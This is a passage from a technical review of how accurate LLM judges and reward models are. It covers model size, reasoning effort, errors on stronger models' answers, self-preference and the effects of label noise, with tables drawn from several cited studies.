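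Growth beyond 4 billion parameters may still help. The judges gained another 6 points on LLMBar between 4 and 32 billion parameters, but this gain was spread over two steps, and 419 examples are too few to reliably detect steps of about 3 points. The tests compared only neighbouring sizes, so none tested the full 6-point gain.

Model family mattered at least as much as size. The best judge on LLMBar scored 22 points above the largest Qwen3 judge, and a different family led on each of the three pairwise datasets. Newer versions were not reliably better. In the second family, four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, neighbouring releases never differed by more than 2.2 points.

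### Reward models that share their training data

The cleanest way to measure how size affects a reward model's accuracy is to train several sizes on the same data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with 26 million preference comparisons, starting from Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One of their tests was *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). In five of its six domains, a grader has to score one good answer above three worse ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The sixth, Ties, uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a grader scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

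| Starting model | Average of all six | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 61.3 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 71.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 | 65.8 | 45.0 | 72.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 77.3 | 46.2 | 73.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 79.8 | 49.1 | 77.0 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.3 | 60.9 | 45.6 | 59.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 76.2 | 45.6 | 69.4 | 67.7 |
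| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 81.2 |

The average score rose with every increase in grader size. In the Qwen3 series, it rose by 17 points over a 13-fold increase in size, or about 4.5 points per doubling. That is far more than the early estimates, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 grader, factuality scores improved by 22 points but mathematics scores by only 5. The smallest Qwen3 grader was also better at mathematics than a Llama grader five times its size. Both had learned from the same comparisons, so the advantage must come from the starting model. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. Their grader built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.6 in mathematics, while one built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 69.9. The starting model also affected average scores across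 skills. At 8 billion parameters, the Llama grader beat the Qwen3 grader by an average of 5.9 points, more than twice what the Qwen3 series gained between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Accuracy gains from size were smaller among larger graders. Malik and colleagues trained graders from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same mix of about 350,000 comparisons. The average score was 72.8 for the smaller grader and 76.1 for the larger. In a second pair, built on Tulu models, the averages were 68.2 and 72.2. In both pairs the larger grader was better at factuality, mathematics and ties, and worse at precise instructions, safety and staying on topic. Each score is the best from a search over training settings. The search covered more settings for the smaller models, so the scores may understate the advantage of size.

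Better training data can make up for a large difference in size. Over seven benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork grader averaged 75.2, whereas the best earlier open grader, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. However, more data alone did little to improve accuracy. In an experiment with an earlier version of the dataset, Liu and colleagues added 12 million comparisons without checking their labels, and the new grader was no better than the original. When they first filtered the comparisons with the help of human annotators and language models, accuracy kept rising as they added more.

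Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, extended the range to 72 billion parameters. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the same 15 million comparisons, which they built from users' votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Then they tracked the loss on three kinds of test as training went on:

- On pairs in which one answer had a deliberate flaw, such as an inserted factual error, the loss fell steadily at every size.
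- On questions with a checkable answer, the smallest model did not improve on any test. The middle one improved on some and got worse on others, including a set of difficult science questions. The largest improved throughout.
- On tests of people's or GPT-4's subjective preferences, more data did not help at any size, and the two larger models did about equally well.

The second result partly resembles approximation error, since more data did not help the smallest model. But the test questions came from different sources than the training data, and a model's loss can rise on unfamiliar questions even while it keeps improving on the kind it trains on.

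### Reasoning effort as a form of capacity

A judge that writes an analysis before its verdict can carry out checks that a network of the same size could not do in a single pass. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this reasoning separately from that of model size. Its judges read records of AI agents operating a computer, often hundreds of steps long. For each step, the judge had to identify the agent's subgoal and decide whether it was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it and whether the step completed it. The judges were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, each run at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives each version's average score against human labels and its total cost at the lowest and highest effort. Independent human annotators score 95.4 on the same labels.

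| Reasoning effort | Luna (smallest) | Terra | Sol (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 ($10) | 77.2 ($95) | 74.8 ($189) |
| Low | 70.6 | 75.6 | 78.4 |
| Medium | 71.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| High | 72.9 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| Extra high | 74.5 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| Maximum | 75.7 ($15) | 80.9 ($155) | 82.0 ($250) |

More reasoning effort could partly make up for a judge's smaller size. Luna at maximum effort matched Terra at low effort for about a sixth of the cost. But the benefit of a larger judge also depended on effort, since Sol was the best judge when it reasoned and worse than Terra when it didn't. A little reasoning was sometimes worse than none, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because a tight limit cuts the analysis short. The maximum setting raised Sol's cost by only a third, because the judges read about 145,000 tokens per task and wrote at most 18,000.

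More reasoning effort seems to help graders mainly on reasoning problems, while larger size seems to help mainly on knowledge questions. Liu and colleagues report that on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, raising OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high effort increased its accuracy from 69% to 90% on reasoning but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge. Among the Skywork reward models, which give a score without writing anything, the Qwen3 graders improved from 62% to 70% on knowledge between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, but stayed at 66% to 67% on reasoning. Each subset has fewer than 160 pairs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if a judge can work out a deduction as it writes but must have learned facts beforehand.

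Two studies seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps small judges in mathematics. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, and did little for safety and knowledge, where it sometimes lowered accuracy. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small judges either 10 tokens or up to 8,192. In mathematics, the 10-token verdict was more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges that could work in both ways.

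This is probably because the judges in SLMJury saw the reference answer, so grading a mathematics solution took little more than checking whether two results matched. The judges in the other study had to find the mistake themselves. SLMJury also counted a verdict as correct if it agreed with a program that compared final answers. A judge that rejected a right answer because its derivation was faulty would therefore have been marked wrong.

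In SLMJury, reasoning helped the smallest judges most. It raised accuracy by 8.5 points for the Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters, by 1.9 points at 1.7 billion and by 0.3 at 4 billion, and lowered it by about 1.5 points at 8 and 14 billion. The effect differed greatly between tasks. At 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy by 23 points on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that larger judges had less to gain from choosing perfectly whether to reason on each example, because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

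Among large models, the effect of more reasoning depends on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, a 2026 study of proof grading, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 2,400 and 10,400 reasoning tokens per proof. The longer reasoning cost four times as much and changed ten of 200 verdicts, but the changes cancelled out, so agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, more reasoning effort raised agreement from 72% to 84%.

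Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that switching ten recent judges between low and medium effort had no effect on accuracy. Those judges were given the correct answer and averaged 96.5%, so they had little room to improve. In tests by Yang and colleagues, taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts helped little because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

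### Errors that shrink and errors that remain

Some judges change their verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3 judge did this on 32% of pairs. The MiniMax releases did it on 12% to 15%, with the highest rate for the newest release. Across all eight judges, the more accurate ones flipped less often, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and flip rate.

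That correlation is partly arithmetic, because a judge that flips on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other. A flip rate of 32% therefore accounts for 16 percentage points of error, averaged over both orders. The smallest judge was wrong on 54% of pairs, so most of its errors had another cause, probably the attractive wrong answers in LLMBar.

Larger graders also rely less on style. RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, includes easy pairs, in which the better answer is more elaborate, and hard pairs, in which the worse answer is more elaborate. The smallest Qwen3 grader in the Skywork series scored 90% on easy pairs and 55% on hard ones. The largest scored 92% and 70%, so the gap shrank from 35 to 22 points.

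The training curves in WorldPM suggest that the grader first learned to favour longer answers, a rule that works for most pairs. Early in training, it was right on 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter. Almost all later progress came from the second group. Larger models depended less on length and formatting. Reasoning may have a similar effect. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that, in a test of bias towards long answers, a small Qwen3 judge gave consistent verdicts 83% of the time when it reasoned and 74% when it did not.

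But a larger grader is less biased only if its training data counteracts the bias. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on other data scored 92% on the easy pairs in RM-Bench and 54% on the hard ones, a wider gap than the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork grader had. Gupta and Joshi also note that larger judges are not reliably harder to fool with answers that have no content.

Other errors persist when both size and effort increase. In OSWorld-Pro, human annotators marked 15.3% of subgoals as infeasible, for example because a menu lacked the option the agent needed. Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% at maximum effort, so more reasoning made it more likely to judge a subgoal feasible. Its score on this label fell from 67.5 to 61.9, and Terra scored almost the same as Sol at maximum effort. Feasibility is harder to judge than the other labels, and people agree on it less often,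 but they still reach 91.6, so human disagreement explains little of the gap.

A study may miss an error that many judges share. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort on 600 answers, and took the majority verdict as the truth for the 553 answers on which at least 90% of the combinations agreed. An error shared by nearly all the judges would have counted as correct, so the average accuracy of 96.5% partly measures agreement among the judges. Even judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. Switching models changed the share of errors that were false positives by up to 56 percentage points.

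Making a grader larger also does not determine what standard it should apply. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled their data on only about 63% of comparisons. The crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with broken links. A larger reward model can narrow its fit gap to such labels, but not the label gap. On a separate test the researchers wrote, their 52-billion-parameter model confidently preferred a polished but subtly wrong account of US elections to an answer that admitted ignorance.

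Disagreement about the standard may also explain why WorldPM found no benefit from size on subjective tests. When Wang, Lin and colleagues adjusted statistically for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the human-labelled tests. Part of the larger model's apparent failure came from its weaker bias towards long answers, which voters on Chatbot Arena still liked.

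## How error depends on the model being graded

The same grader can be much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions about train times. Some wrong answers are blatant. If a model adds 1 hour 35 minutes to 14:40 and writes 15:75, the grader can reject the answer without doing the sum, because that time doesn't exist. A subtle mistake, such as 16:05, looks like any other arrival time. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct answers, and rejects every blatant mistake but only 20% of subtle ones.

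| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 120 |
| Blatant mistakes | 100 | 0 |
| Subtle mistakes | 20 | 80 |
| Right verdicts | 76 + 100 + 4 = 180 (90%) | 114 + 0 + 16 = 130 (65%) |
| False-positive rate | 16/120 = 13% | 64/80 = 80% |
| J | 0.82 | 0.15 |

The verifier is the same in both columns. It is less accurate on the strong model's answers because of the kind of mistakes that model makes. The strong model's larger share of correct answers doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, because with a false-positive rate of 13% the verifier would have been right on 92% of that model's answers. These mistakes also make the gap between the models look larger. The verifier accepts 46% of the weak model's answers and 89% of the strong model's, a gap of 43 points, when the true gap is 20.

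### Fifteen models grading one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this effect with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, using each model as both generator and verifier. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 problems testing college-level knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the verifiers judged eight of those answers, half of them correct where possible, without seeing a reference answer. The study reports true-positive rates (the share of correct answers accepted) and true-negative rates (the share of wrong answers rejected).

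Verifiers missed a much larger share of strong generators' mistakes than of weak generators' mistakes. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. True-positive rates were mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly with generator strength. Gupta and Joshi cite the fall from 68% to 17% when discussing how verifier errors change during training. However, the experiment compared two models, neither trained against the verifier, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

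Differences in problem difficulty are unlikely to explain the fall, because Zhou and colleagues calculated true-negative rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and used one wrong answer per problem from each generator. The verifier and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, which may explain some of the fall. But the rate also fell for nearly all the other verifiers in all three subjects. It also fell for a 235-billion-parameter verifier and, less steeply, for two verifiers that reasoned at length.

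The proposed explanation is that strong models' mistakes tend to be consistent with the rest of their reasoning, which makes them harder to detect. One problem asked for the probability that two random picks from the first six primes have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and answered 1. The verifier only had to spot the contradiction. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and reason consistently from there. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. These flaws were rarer in wrong answers from stronger generators. This fits the explanation, but it is a correlation, and GPT-4.1-mini may itself overlook errors in well-written solutions.

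Verifiers rejected more correct answers on problems that few of the 15 models could solve, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. In a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts, Gupta and Joshi found a false-negative rate of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Verifiers often solve a problem themselves and compare answers, so they can reject a correct answer when their own solution is wrong. On a puzzle about two bags of coloured balls, GPT-4o calculated a probability of 1/5 and rejected the correct answer, 1/3. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind.

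Models that solved more problems were generally better verifiers, but the relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates levelled off at about 0.65 as verifiers became more capable. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out answers they judged wrong. On answers from strong generators, which were harder to grade, the two filters did about equally well, and neither raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 points.

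### Fixed tests and adjustable thresholds

Graders that are ordinary programs, rather than learned models, also make more errors when grading stronger models. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed solutions by 17 models to HumanEval, a set of coding problems. The original unit tests graded the solutions, and an extended set of tests determined which were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Presumably Vicuna-7B's wrong solutions tended to fail on ordinary inputs, while GPT-4o's tended to fail only on unusual inputs that the original tests left out.

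Reward models may accept more wrong answers from larger models because of how the threshold is set, rather than because the mistakes are subtler. Iyengar compared answers to 500 mathematics problems by the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more of them, about what chance would produce. The larger model's answers scored higher whether they were right or wrong, and the separate thresholds corrected for this.

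This result is encouraging for developers who use reward models, but two generators from one family are a narrow test. To set the thresholds, a developer needs some known-correct answers from each generator. Unit tests and judges that write only "correct" or "incorrect" have no threshold to adjust, so the remedy cannot be applied to them.

### When a small grader can judge a larger model

A small grader can judge a larger model if grading takes less ability than answering, as it can when the grader is given the correct answer. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters that gives a second opinion whenever an answer-matching rule rejects an answer. Using it in training improved the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by only 6%. But reference answers can be wrong, as 11% of HumanEval's solutions are. A grader that follows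 a wrong reference rejects correct answers, which penalizes strong models most because they give more correct answers.

Other problems are easier to check than to solve. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the train example, the gain is 43 points for the weak model and 4 for the strong one. Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for factual questions, where checking an answer requires the same knowledge as giving it.

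Multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector exposes most wrong matrix products with far less work than recomputing the product, though Lu and colleagues also count matrix multiplication among the tasks with no shortcut for checking. The shortcut helps only if the grader uses it, and judges don't always use the easy checks available to them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one task was to infer a rule from example grids. In 89% to 100% of wrongful acceptances, the judge adopted the stronger model's rule and went through that model's worked examples, but never tried the rule on the grid held back for testing.

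A developer can also break a judgment into parts that a small grader can handle. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about medical images, where checking an answer usually means reading the image again. Six small open models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. The researchers then reduced the disagreement between an accepted answer and a rival one to a single visual detail, and had the model look for that detail without seeing either answer. This check overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones. At those rates, it fixes more verdicts than it gets wrong only if more than about a third of the accepted answers are wrong, so it would do more harm than good when grading a model that is usually right.

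Splitting a judgment into a checklist has its own problems. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that even frontier models commonly count an item as fully met on partial evidence or add requirements that the item doesn't contain.

Whether a grader can solve the task itself may predict its error better than its size does. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a frontier judge solved a task about intervals in only one of three attempts, and praised a bug that reflected its own misunderstanding. A smaller, cheaper judge solved the task all three times and was not misled by the bug. Three attempts is a very small sample, but a developer can run this kind of test for pennies before choosing a judge.

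### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers doesn't establish this, because a good model's answers are often better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a reference judgment of that answer's quality. But a judge may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right.

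Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues controlled for this (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026). They took questions that the judge had answered badly and measured the probability that it preferred its own answer to a better one from another model. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from a third model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared.

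The rest was concentrated in certain models and tasks. The table gives results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Judge | Wrong answers tested | Probability of preferring its own wrong answer | Excess over a third model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173 | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 111 | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70 | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 | 67.6% | 17.1 |
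| Qwen2.5 72B | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 210 | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 145 | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 109 | 46.8% | 7.3 |

On this test, self-preference grew with size in both families, but on mathematics problems none of the Llama judges showed any. Large models also make fewer mistakes, so their results are based on fewer questions. A large model's mistakes are probably more coherent than those of the models that replaced it, which would make them more convincing to any judge. This difference in coherence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Roytburg and colleagues got consistent but less precise results when they used only replacements with similar overall accuracy.

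Judges can also favour answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers that the judges had not written themselves. Counting ties as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons under the Qwen judge and 54.4% under the other three judges, a gap of 7.6 points. Yi's answers won 49.7% under the Yi judge and 42.1% under the others. That gap is also 7.6 points, although 49.7% alone would not suggest bias. The gap was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

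Controlling for human judgments of quality did not weaken the effect, although the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs. Familiarity may partly explain the effect. Judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference on average across ten judges after controlling for quality. But the judges varied a great deal, so the near-zero average is a poor guide to any one of them.

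### Shared mistakes

A grader can accept its own mistakes without favoring its own writing. If a model misreads a scan when answering a question, it will probably misread it again when checking the answer. When the models in the medical-image study answered again without seeing their original wrong answer, they repeated the error or gave a compatible answer 79.0% of the time.

Jin and colleagues also had all six models judge their own and each other's wrong answers without being told which model wrote each one. They adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's mistakes were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the verifier had written it. At those odds, a verifier that accepts half of other models' mistakes would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

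Similar models share mistakes too. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the generator's. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Generator strength may explain part of this contrast, because a strong model's mistakes are hard for any verifier to catch, and the other families include many weaker models. The medical-image study adjusts for generator strength, but covers only small models and one kind of task.

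A grader from a different family than the model it grades is therefore a sensible choice, though it won't catch mistakes that models of every family make. A larger grader from the same family may miss more mistakes than a smaller one from another, so developers need to compare candidates on the outputs of the model they want to grade. They also need to repeat the comparison when that model changes, especially if they train it against the grader.

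## Random errors in the labels a grader learns from

Labellers get tired, misread answers and sometimes click the wrong button. The simplest model of such slips gives every label the same probability e of coming out reversed, whichever pair it belongs to. If careful labellers prefer *a* to *b* with probability P, a recorded label favours *a* either because the labeller preferred *a* and made no slip, or because the labeller preferred *b* and slipped. The observed probability is therefore

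(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P.

On the train question, where P is 0.75, a flip rate of 25% lowers the observed probability to 0.625, so *a* still wins most of the time. Flipping multiplies P's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2e, so the order of any pair stays correct as long as e is below 0.5. At e = 0.5, the labels contain no information about the answers.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Without flips, 12 labels are enough for *a*'s expected lead to reach two standard errors, but with 25% flips, 60 are needed. Halving the lead quadruples the number of labels needed, and the rest of the increase comes from the greater variance of a more even split. As a rule of thumb, the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same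 factor from an upper bound for direct preference optimization, assuming that the flip rate is known and the training loss corrects for it.

Flips also distort the scores by shrinking large gaps proportionally more than small ones. At 25% flips, the gap on the train question falls from 1.1 to 0.51, but a gap of 5 falls to 1.08, because no answer can win more than 75% of the recorded comparisons. The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent. If *a* scores 2 above *b* and *b* scores 2 above *c*, the observed log-odds are 0.80 for each of those pairs and 1.05 for *a* against *c*. Under Bradley-Terry, the last figure would be 1.60. Flips therefore create some structural error even when the true preferences fit Bradley-Terry.

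### Close calls and arbitrary labels

Some randomness in labels is harmless. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a quarter of labels favour the lower-scoring answer when the two scores differ by 1.1, but only 2% do when they differ by 4. A grader needs this pattern to learn how large each gap is. But uniform errors flip labels on obvious pairs as often as on close ones, and the loss counts these flips as real disagreement.

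In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth for 300,000 pairs of answers. When they sampled each label with its Bradley-Terry probability instead of always choosing the higher-scoring answer, 33.6% of the labels changed. Flipping labels uniformly at random at that rate would multiply the data needed by about nine, but the sampled changes fall mostly on pairs with close scores, where a wrong label matters less.

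Aouad and colleagues then trained reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on increasingly large portions of the data, and used each to select the best of many answers. The true reward of the selected answers grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with or without the noise. This curve explained about 95% to 96% of the variation with noise, compared with 99% without it. These results are weak evidence about whether larger graders tolerate noise better, because the fit measures the shape of the curve rather than the reward lost, and the largest grader, with 4 billion parameters, learned only from noiseless labels.

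A labeller who picks at random between two labels is still right half the time. Replacing a share r of the labels with coin flips is therefore equivalent to flipping r/2 of them, and it multiplies the signal by 1 − r. "50% noise" can mean that a paper flipped half the labels, which makes them worthless, or that it replaced half with coin flips, which is equivalent to flipping 25%.

### The margin condition

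Luo and colleagues use their margin condition to define how clear the preferences in a dataset are. Take the best answer to each prompt and any other answer. The condition requires that the best answer's probability of winning is within t of one half on at most a share

c × t^(a/(1 − a))

of prompts, where c is a constant and a, between 0 and 1, is larger when preferences are clearer. If c is 1, at most 10% of prompts can be closer than 60–40 when a = 1/2, and at most 1% when a = 2/3. As a approaches 1, close calls disappear.

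Under this condition, regret is at most a constant times

(squared error of the scores)^(1/(3 − 2a)).

The exponent rises from 1/3 without the condition to 1/2 when a = 1/2 and almost 1 when a is close to 1. If the squared error falls by a factor of 100, the bound on regret falls by a factor of 4.6, 10 or nearly 100 respectively. Clear preferences help because a small error in the scores can only reverse the order of answers that are nearly tied.

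A simple argument gives a better exponent. If a grader chooses the wrong one of two answers, the error in its score difference is at least as large as the true gap, which is the regret. Average regret is therefore at most the average size of that error, which is at most the square root of its mean square. This gives an exponent of 1/2 without a margin condition, and adding the condition raises it to 1/(2 − a). Clear preferences still help, but by less than Luo and colleagues' exponents suggest.

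Flipping every label with the same probability leaves a unchanged but increases c, because it brings every pair closer to an even split. When a = 2/3, a flip rate of 25% quadruples c.

Luo and colleagues also tested ambiguous labels in their simulation. They redrew the preference probabilities for between 10% and 80% of the 16,384 training comparisons at random between 0.4 and 0.6, then measured regret on clean test data. Regret rose and became more variable as the redrawn share increased, under both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian models and for three different reward functions. The redrawn probabilities had no connection to the true reward, so this was closer to replacing labels with coin flips than to adding pairs of nearly equal quality. At 80%, the signal shrinks to a fifth, and the 16,384 comparisons are worth about as much as 655 intact ones. The network had 4 layers of width 64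 throughout, so the experiment does not show how the effect of ambiguity varies with network size.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped up to half the labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Wu trained two kinds of reward model for one pass on each version of the dataset. One was built on the language model DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and the other on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion. Wu then tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

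The table compares DeBERTa's loss of accuracy with what the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule predicts. The prediction assumes that each halving of the data lowers accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 points, as the early estimates from Anthropic and WebGPT imply.

| Labels swapped | Equivalent number of unswapped comparisons | Predicted fall in accuracy | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 102,900 | 0.7–1.2 points | 0.9 |
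| 20% | 57,900 | 1.5–2.7 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 25,700 | 2.7–4.8 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0 | to chance | 17.4 |

The agreement may be partly luck, since the estimates come from other models. But it suggests that reward models seem so robust to random errors because swapping labels is like discarding data, which reduces accuracy only slightly when the dataset is large.

Wu also measured the reward margin, the average score of the answers labelled better minus that of the others, which fell much faster than accuracy. Swapping 16.3% of labels halved it for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma. A smaller margin does not by itself mean a worse grader, since halving every gap would not change which answer wins, though Wu treats the margin as the signal that accuracy fails to capture. The changes in individual verdicts are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the grader's preference differed from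 the clean model's on 11.3% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would happen between any two training runs.

The two margin figures do not establish that larger graders resist noise better, though Wu suggests that capacity may matter. The two models differ in more than size. DeBERTa is an encoder, which reads a text in both directions, and Gemma is a decoder, which reads from left to right. They also had different pretraining, learning rates and numbers of repetitions.

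The estimate that Gemma's margin halves at 32.6% swapped labels is also oddly high. If a grader matched the observed probabilities exactly, swapping 25% of the labels would at least halve every gap, so the margin would halve by that point. One pass of training may have left Gemma's gaps too small even on clean labels. The estimate also comes from a fitted curve with no measurements between 30% and 50%.

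The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 as the share of swapped labels rose from zero to 30%. At 50%, where the labels were random, the grader had learned nothing about quality but still tended to favour longer answers, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score.

Wu infers a baseline error rate of 10% to 15% in the original labels from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. This estimate seems low, because if both groups made independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would require each to be wrong about 25% of the time. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) also cites reports that more than 25% of the feedback in this dataset is inconsistent.

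Asking labellers to justify their choices may not catch such errors. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between answers and then explained their choices. The page showed them the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen 200 times, and they failed to point out the switch 91% of the time.

Other studies also find that accuracy falls slowly at first as label errors increase. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports results for a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF by direct preference optimization. Its accuracy was 63.3% with no added label flips, 62.9% with 20% flipped, 58.5% with 30% and 57.0% with 40%. Flips that depended on answer length lowered accuracy to 51.7% at a rate of only 10%. Policy training seems to tolerate errors in its rewards similarly well, since *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports little harm in most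 settings when up to 30% of the reference answers are wrong.

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one that writes an evaluation before giving a score. The ordinary model's best benchmark score fell steadily as 10% and then 20% of the labels were flipped, and reached chance at 50%. The model that writes evaluations partly recovered at 50%. When half the labels are flipped at random, they contain no information, so its remaining ability must have come from elsewhere. Jian and colleagues point to an earlier stage of training as one source.

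### Replacing graded labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama grader on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", after replacing some labels with levels chosen at random. Three of the seven levels favour the wrong answer and one is a tie, so a random replacement reverses the preference only 43% of the time.

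| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

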